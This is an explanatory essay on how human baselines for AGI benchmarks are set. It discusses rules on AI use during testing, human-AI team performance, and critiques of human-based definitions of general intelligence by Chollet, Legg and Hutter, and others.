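ARC Prize avoided most of this problem by bringing people to a testing centre. That is the obvious solution for a 90-minute session of games, but it would cost far more for a project that takes several days.

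### Developers who won't work without AI

Supervision can stop people from using AI, but they can still refuse to take part. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to repeat a study of how AI affects programmers' speed. The first study, in early 2025, had found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. In August 2025, METR began a second study with 57 developers. They listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

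More developers than before refused to join METR's study because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

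Holding back tasks can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI, and AI cuts five of them to one hour but doesn't help with the rest. AI would reduce the total from 40 hours to 25, a saving of 37.5%. If she holds back four of the five tasks where AI helps, the remaining six take 24 hours without AI and 21 with it, a saving of only 12.5%. METR estimated that AI saved its returning developers 18% of their time and its new developers 4%, but it considers both figures unreliable and probably too low.

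Benchmark organisers choose the tasks, so participants can't withhold any, but people can still decline to take part, and this affects the baseline. It could be too high if the programmers who agree to work without AI are unusually good at it, or too low if the best programmers turn down $50 an hour. The same concern applies to any new human times for METR's time horizons. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. That seems right for baselines too, though it would make long tasks even more expensive to measure.

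### Three rules for the laptop

An organiser who wants to test people with a computer has three main options. They can ban AI, allow only a particular model or whatever was available on a particular date, or let people use whatever they normally use.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the same people take the same test under each rule. The pass mark is their average score, and a new model scores 70%.

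| Rule | People's score | Result for a model that scores 70% |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | Passes by 30 points |
| The AI of a fixed date | 60% | Passes by 10 points |
| Whatever people normally use | 85% | Fails by 15 points |

A company could truthfully announce that its model beats people with computers, and a critic could truthfully reply that it doesn't.

The 40% also depends on people obeying the ban. If those who cheat score 85%, as they do with their usual tools, the measured baseline is 40 points plus 45 times the share who cheat, and the model fails once that share reaches two-thirds. At the rate Xu and Malkin found on Prolific, the baseline would be about 44%, and the model would still pass comfortably. At the rate on Mechanical Turk, it would be about 78%, and the model would fail a baseline that the organisers believed was free of AI.

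Allowing one specified AI model is easier to enforce than banning AI, since people have less reason to cheat when they already have help. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems build AI agents for a simulated business user, let people use the coding assistant Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. The benchmark's own agent did worse than the better of the two attempts on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either. With only two people per task, one unusually good or bad attempt can change the comparison. The human scores are also for people with access to Opus 4.8, which a reader who sees only the scores could easily miss.

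Using the same model every year keeps the standard constant, so organisers can compare this year's systems with last year's. But the standard also goes out of date. In five years, people with Opus 4.8 may no longer seem a sensible reference group, and Anthropic may no longer offer the model.

The last rule comes closest to ordinary work, but its baseline rises whenever people's usual tools improve. It also lets people use the model that the organisers want to test, and anyone who does can in principle match its score by copying its answers.

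The order of the scores in the table isn't guaranteed either. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks, and some of the beginners had access to AI models. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the main sequence, which was not significantly different from the completion rate without it. The tasks involved real equipment, and good advice may be less useful for such work than manual skill.

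AI can erase the gap between beginners and experts on computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI models outscored human experts on two biology benchmarks (41% to 31% and 28% to 22%), but the experts outscored them on a third (33% to 25%). An organiser who allows AI therefore can't assume that a sample of experts will set a higher baseline than a sample of clerks.

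The ban seems best for claims about general intelligence, despite its drawback, because it is the only one of the three rules under which AI models contribute nothing to the human score. That score can't replace one collected under the last rule, or the reverse, and the last rule is more useful to an employer who is thinking of replacing a bookkeeper, since the bookkeeper will have her usual tools at work.

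### Do people add anything to a strong model?

Under the second and third rules, the baseline is the score of a person and an AI model working together. Researchers have measured many times whether the person improves on the model's results or makes them worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a small correction for small samples. If the spread is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points.

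The pairs beat people alone by 0.64 but did 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. So AI usually helped people, but an organiser who wanted the highest score should usually have let the better of the two work alone.

The average hides a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments showed both results with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

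| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In nearly all the experiments, the person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone when they had to choose among fixed options, as in most AGI tests, and may have done slightly better when they had to create something.

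Most of those experiments used older AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers up to October 2026, and found much the same result. Pairs did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only a small part of this work, so individual entries may be wrong. The 0.35 figure is also based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself.

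Trials with doctors fit this pattern, though less clearly. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, doctors with a model scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a later trial with 70 clinicians and a system designed for collaboration. The clinician and the AI each gave an opinion, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% without it. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the pairs, so there is no proof that the clinicians lowered the score, but also no sign that they raised it.

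*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could choose the right answer when given one from a person and one from a model. The study collected answers from more than 420 members of the public and from GPT-5-mini, a fairly small model. Individuals were right 43.5% of the time and the model 68.9%. The software picked whichever answer seemed more reliable, based on how confident the person and the model were, and the best version was right 69.3% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even software that always chose correctly between them would have reached only about 78%.

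### When the person becomes the weaker part

A person can be worse than a model and still improve its score, as long as she catches enough of its mistakes. Let *m* be the share of questions the model gets right alone. Suppose she fixes a share *f* of its mistakes and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers. Together they score

pair = m(1 − s) + (1 − m)f

She helps only if the mistakes she fixes outnumber the answers she spoils, which means

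m < f / (f + s)

If a person fixes 30% of a model's mistakes and spoils 5% of its correct answers, her changes raise the score only when the model alone scores below about 86%. With a model that scores 70%, the pair gets 75.5%. With one that scores 95%, the pair gets about 92%, so she would have done better to copy the model's answers. She is equally careful in both cases, but the better model leaves her fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers to spoil.

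In the bird experiment, people must have fixed at least 63% of the AI's mistakes to raise accuracy from 73% to 90%. Members of the public seem much less able to do this on hard general questions. When Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, people's accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the model was right but only five where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could have been chance.

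The exceptions tend to be tests on which models are still weak. In the biology study, *LLM Novice Uplift*, beginners with AI scored 28% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, while the best model alone scored 21%. On LAB-Bench, the beginners with AI scored 42% and the best model alone scored 61%. The comparison is rough because not every beginner will have used the best model, but we would expect a similar pattern from the limit in the formula.

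If people use an AI model during the test, the organiser needs the model's score on its own as well as the baseline. The invented 85% from the table could mean that people fixed at least half the mistakes of a model that scores 70% alone, or that they lowered a newer model's score from 90% to 85%.

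## Why do critics reject a human yardstick?

Several critics think people are the wrong standard for general intelligence. A carefully collected human baseline shows how well some people did under known conditions, not whether people are the right standard.

### Are people general?

Yann LeCun returned to his dispute with Demis Hassabis in a position paper he co-wrote, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). The paper develops his claim that human intelligence seems general only to humans. On this view, even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

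The paper then judges definitions of AGI by whether the goal is achievable, whether it is consistent with the word "general" and whether anyone could measure progress towards it. The well-educated adult of Hendrycks and colleagues fails on consistency, because a human standard isn't general. OpenAI's charter appears twice in the table of failures. One row calls it inconsistent because it covers only valuable work, and the other calls it unmeasurable because the list of tasks keeps growing. (The first of these rows credits OpenAI's wording to Morris and colleagues by mistake.)

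Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the human yardstick with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. It would be measured by how fast it learns new skills, and would not need to have them all at once. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to do best, and say that separate AIs should handle tasks as different as protein folding and folding laundry.

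The clerk isn't an SAI, with or without a laptop. But the definition of an SAI still depends on human performance, because nobody can show that a system outperforms humans at a task without knowing how well humans do it. The paper describes human baselines as a distraction on the way to superhuman ability, yet confirming that a system had reached that level would require thousands of these baselines.

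Measuring learning speed also involves choices, such as which average to use. Suppose system A learns one job in a day and another in 20 days, while system B takes five days and ten. B is faster on the ordinary average (7.5 days against 10.5), but A is faster on the geometric mean (about 4.5 against 7.1). Someone also has to choose the jobs and decide when a system has learned them. SAI covers only tasks with "utility", which the paper doesn't define, although it mentions economic value and social agreement as possible meanings.

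### Efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet had already accepted that people are specialised, but drew the opposite conclusion. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, even in places where humans did not evolve, but would die at once on the surface of Venus. We still find it useful to call some people fitter than others. In the same way, human intelligence is general within a limited range of tasks.

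Chollet therefore thinks that a test must specify its range, and that human tasks are the only range we can currently assess meaningfully. He writes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". Goldfeder and colleagues call "general in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms. This seems too strict, since "general" can describe something broad but limited, such as a general store.

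They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which Hassabis had mentioned too. Chollet points out that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, but the problems that matter in our universe are a very uneven sample of them. So the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is good at everything people do.

Within the chosen range, he wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills rather than how skilled it is. His definition takes account of three things:

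- *Priors* are what the system knows at the start.
- *Experience* is the practice or data it gets.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is, roughly, how much the new situations differ from the ones it has practised.

If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Without these controls, a developer can make a system skilled just by giving it enough training data. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions soon found, within days, reliable ways to beat it.

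Chollet lists the clerk's problem, multiplying ten-digit numbers, among the tasks that human minds are not suited to, because it needs so much working memory. He adds in a footnote that outside resources can make people incrementally more general but never universal. The laptop therefore widens the range of things the clerk can do. But Chollet says that when an engineer writes a program to solve a particular kind of problem, the only intelligence at work is the engineer's. On that view, the spreadsheet's arithmetic is evidence of its programmers' intelligence.

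Chollet's definition is hard to apply because examiners rarely know what a test-taker has already learned. A company may not disclose its training data, and the clerk couldn't list everything she has practised. ARC-AGI-3, which grew out of Chollet's ideas, counts the moves a player makes in a game but not the player's earlier training, so its score covers only part of his definition.

### When "human" has no fixed meaning

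*The Relativity of AGI* points out that people differ in things such as education and access to tools, which leaves "human-level" without a definite meaning. There is also no agreed standard set of tasks or way to combine the scores.

The paper's solution is to write every claim about AGI in the form

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where A is the agent, T is the set of tasks, μ says how often each task comes up, Π is the scoring rule and B is the budget. The budget covers computing power, memory, practice, time and the use of tools. A claim that leaves any of these out has no definite meaning.

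One of the paper's impossibility theorems seems to threaten any benchmark, even one that specifies its people and tools. According to the paper, an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from being an AGI. The proof works by adding more of a task the agent fails to the test.

Suppose the rules allow a 5% failure rate, and the clerk, working on paper, gets everything right except ten-digit products. The original test has none, and she fails a new test only if they make up more than 5% of it. A test-taker who was already close to the limit could fail after a smaller change. But the proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate the rules allow, so it doesn't support the words "arbitrarily small".

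*The Relativity of AGI* also proves that no finite set of results can settle whether an agent is an AGI for every possible mix of tasks, because an unknown mix might contain failures the examiner hasn't seen. If the benchmark fixes the mix, ordinary statistics are enough. An examiner who draws 1,000 tasks at random from that mix and sees 30 failures can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is between 2% and about 4%, which is under the limit.

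The paper also argues that no program could read an agent's description and decide correctly in every case whether the agent is an AGI. An examiner can test a single agent without such a program, by giving it a fixed set of tasks and a time limit and then marking the answers.

One of the paper's conditions for AGI is that an agent must score higher with tools than without them, by at least a set amount. The clerk could meet this condition by using her spreadsheet well, but an agent that already got full marks without tools could not, because it would have no room to improve.

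So the argument works against the phrase "human-level" on its own, but not against a benchmark that specifies its people, tools, tasks and scoring rule. Epoch AI specified most of these for its mathematics contest. The 19% score on FrontierMath is clear as an average for those teams under the contest's rules, but it would be wrong to say that "humans" score 19%. The theorems are a good reason not to assume that the same teams would do equally well on other problems.

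### A measure that leaves people out

If people are an awkward standard for intelligence, one option is to define it without them. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt. After reviewing psychologists' definitions, they described intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

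An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one example, someone tosses two coins, and the player keeps them if she correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, she should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes her guess.

Their measure adds up an agent's results over all the environments that a computer could simulate, with the limit that no environment can pay a total reward of more than 1:

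Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a single environment rather than a mix of tasks, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Σ sums the results over all environments. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

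If there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits, their weights would be 1/4, 1/16 and 1/1024. A learner that earns 0.8 and 0.6 in the first two and 0.1 in the third, chess, would score about 0.238. A chess computer that earns 0 in the first two and a perfect 1 at chess would score about 0.001. Legg and Hutter want this result because they regard Deep Blue as too narrow to have much general intelligence.

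They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will predict 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and predicts 58. Ordinary IQ tests reward the simpler answer too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor to define intelligence. Preferring the simpler of two explanations is different from giving more weight to success in simple environments, and their intelligence formula requires both.

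Nobody can calculate the score exactly. An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any program that describes the environment gives us an upper limit, but we can't always rule out a shorter one, because some shorter programs run for a very long time and no general method can determine which of them will eventually stop. There are also infinitely many environments to test. Legg and Hutter accept this and call their formula a definition, which practical tests can only approximate.

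Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition of universal intelligence as unachievable because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. But universal intelligence is a scale rather than a pass mark, so even an agent that acts at random has a place on it.

A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter say that switching between reasonable languages changes the complexity by only a small constant, but a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000. If the language in my example had chess built in and could describe it in one bit, the chess computer would score 0.5 and the learner about 0.29. So although the measure has no human reference group, its scores depend on a language that a person has to choose.

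The clerk would have a score too, because the definition counts a human pressing buttons on a keyboard as an agent. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would do much better than some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input. The laptop might not raise her score. In their framework the environment waits for each action, so working slowly doesn't lower her score, and with endless paper and no mistakes she could follow any program the laptop can run. The measure therefore ignores the limits on time and memory that make a laptop useful.

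### Who chose the weights?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give universal intelligence as an example of "presuming value-neutrality", one of six traps they see in research on AGI. Researchers fall into this trap when they present a goal as purely technical although it depends on social or ethical judgements. Intelligence, like health, depends on such judgements, because calling an ability intelligent partly means that we think it is worth having.

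Tests based on people involve the same kind of judgement. GPT-5 scores 57% on the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues when all ten abilities have equal weight. If mathematics counted for half and the other nine shared the rest equally, the same answers would earn about 76%. If storing long-term memories counted for half instead, they would earn about 32%. Equal weights may be sensible, but they are not neutral. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the separate scores, which at least lets readers apply their own weights.

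Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further and want researchers to stop treating AGI as the main goal of AI research. They recommend a variety of specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. They consider the reply that researchers could simply define AGI better, and accept that Morris and colleagues arguably avoid some of the traps. But they think a single goal for the whole field conflicts with having many, and that the words "intelligence" and "general" will encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them.

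This is a stronger case against AGI as a goal than against human baselines. A benchmark that tests whether a system can keep a company's accounts as well as its bookkeeper does still compares a machine with a person, but it has a specific purpose, and the people affected can argue about whether that purpose is a good one.

### The claim that machines already qualify

These critics think a human standard is too narrow or too vague, but four researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics think AI already meets a fair version of it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues made this case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their claim that generally intelligent machines exist "by reasonable standards", once we clear up some confusions, compare fairly and avoid human-centred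 bias.

A summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego explains that they don't rely on a single test. They look at three levels of evidence, each more demanding than the last:

1. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in Turing's test.
2. The expert level includes gold medals at academic olympiads, problem solving at PhD level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
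3. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and his co-authors say that leading language models already meet the first two, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third, which few humans meet.

The clerk reaches the first level easily. She doesn't reach the second, because she has no olympiad medal or doctorate, and a laptop without AI wouldn't be enough to earn her either. If we still think she is generally intelligent, the expert level can only be extra evidence, not a requirement. This is the most reasonable way to read the comment, and it avoids the mistake of asking a machine to match all of humanity when no individual could.

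But the same evidence can be weaker when it comes from a machine. Johnson says that the comment assesses AI in the same way as we assess people. Rodney Brooks has warned about judging AI programs this way, and Chollet explains why. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, which suggests that she can learn other things. A chess program's success doesn't suggest this. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly remember tomorrow what you tell her today, but GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. The models that Chen and colleagues discuss are far broader than a chess program, so their success is much better evidence than Deep Blue's, though still weaker than the same results from a person.

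Another reply, the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that the comment switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. It grants that models do many of the clever things people do, but says the bigger problem is the question itself. The distinction matters because many people use "AGI" to mean more than general intelligence in a machine. The clerk, for example, is generally intelligent but doesn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, and the same could easily be true of a system.

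Another critic objects to comparing people and models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. On this view, human intelligence is a natural phenomenon from which we get the concept of intelligence, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting text. The warning against judging by answers alone is fair, as Ned Block's machine showed. But we can know that a model predicts text without knowing how it solves a new problem, just as we can know that neurons fire without knowing how the clerk solves one.

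Goldfeder and colleagues cite the comment as a sign of how confused the term has become. They disagree with it less than they seem to, because they could accept every result the comment relies on and still deny that either people or models are general.

### When a contract depends on the answer

The choice of standard had financial consequences for Microsoft and OpenAI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite news reports from December 2024 that the two companies had signed an agreement in 2023 under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. No human meets that standard, but a narrow product could if enough customers paid for it. A system could also come to meet it with no change in its abilities if cheaper electricity raised its profits.

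With no settled way to decide what counts as AGI, the experts on the panel in the revised agreement of October 2025 could easily have disagreed even if they accepted the same test results. An expert who followed Hendrycks and colleagues would have rejected GPT-5, with its score of 57%, while one who agreed with Chen and colleagues could have accepted the leading models of early 2026.

If Greg Brockman is right that the term no longer affects the agreement, the panel will never have to choose. Other companies that want to tie payments to AGI could avoid much of the problem by writing the tasks, the permitted tools and the scoring rule into the contract.
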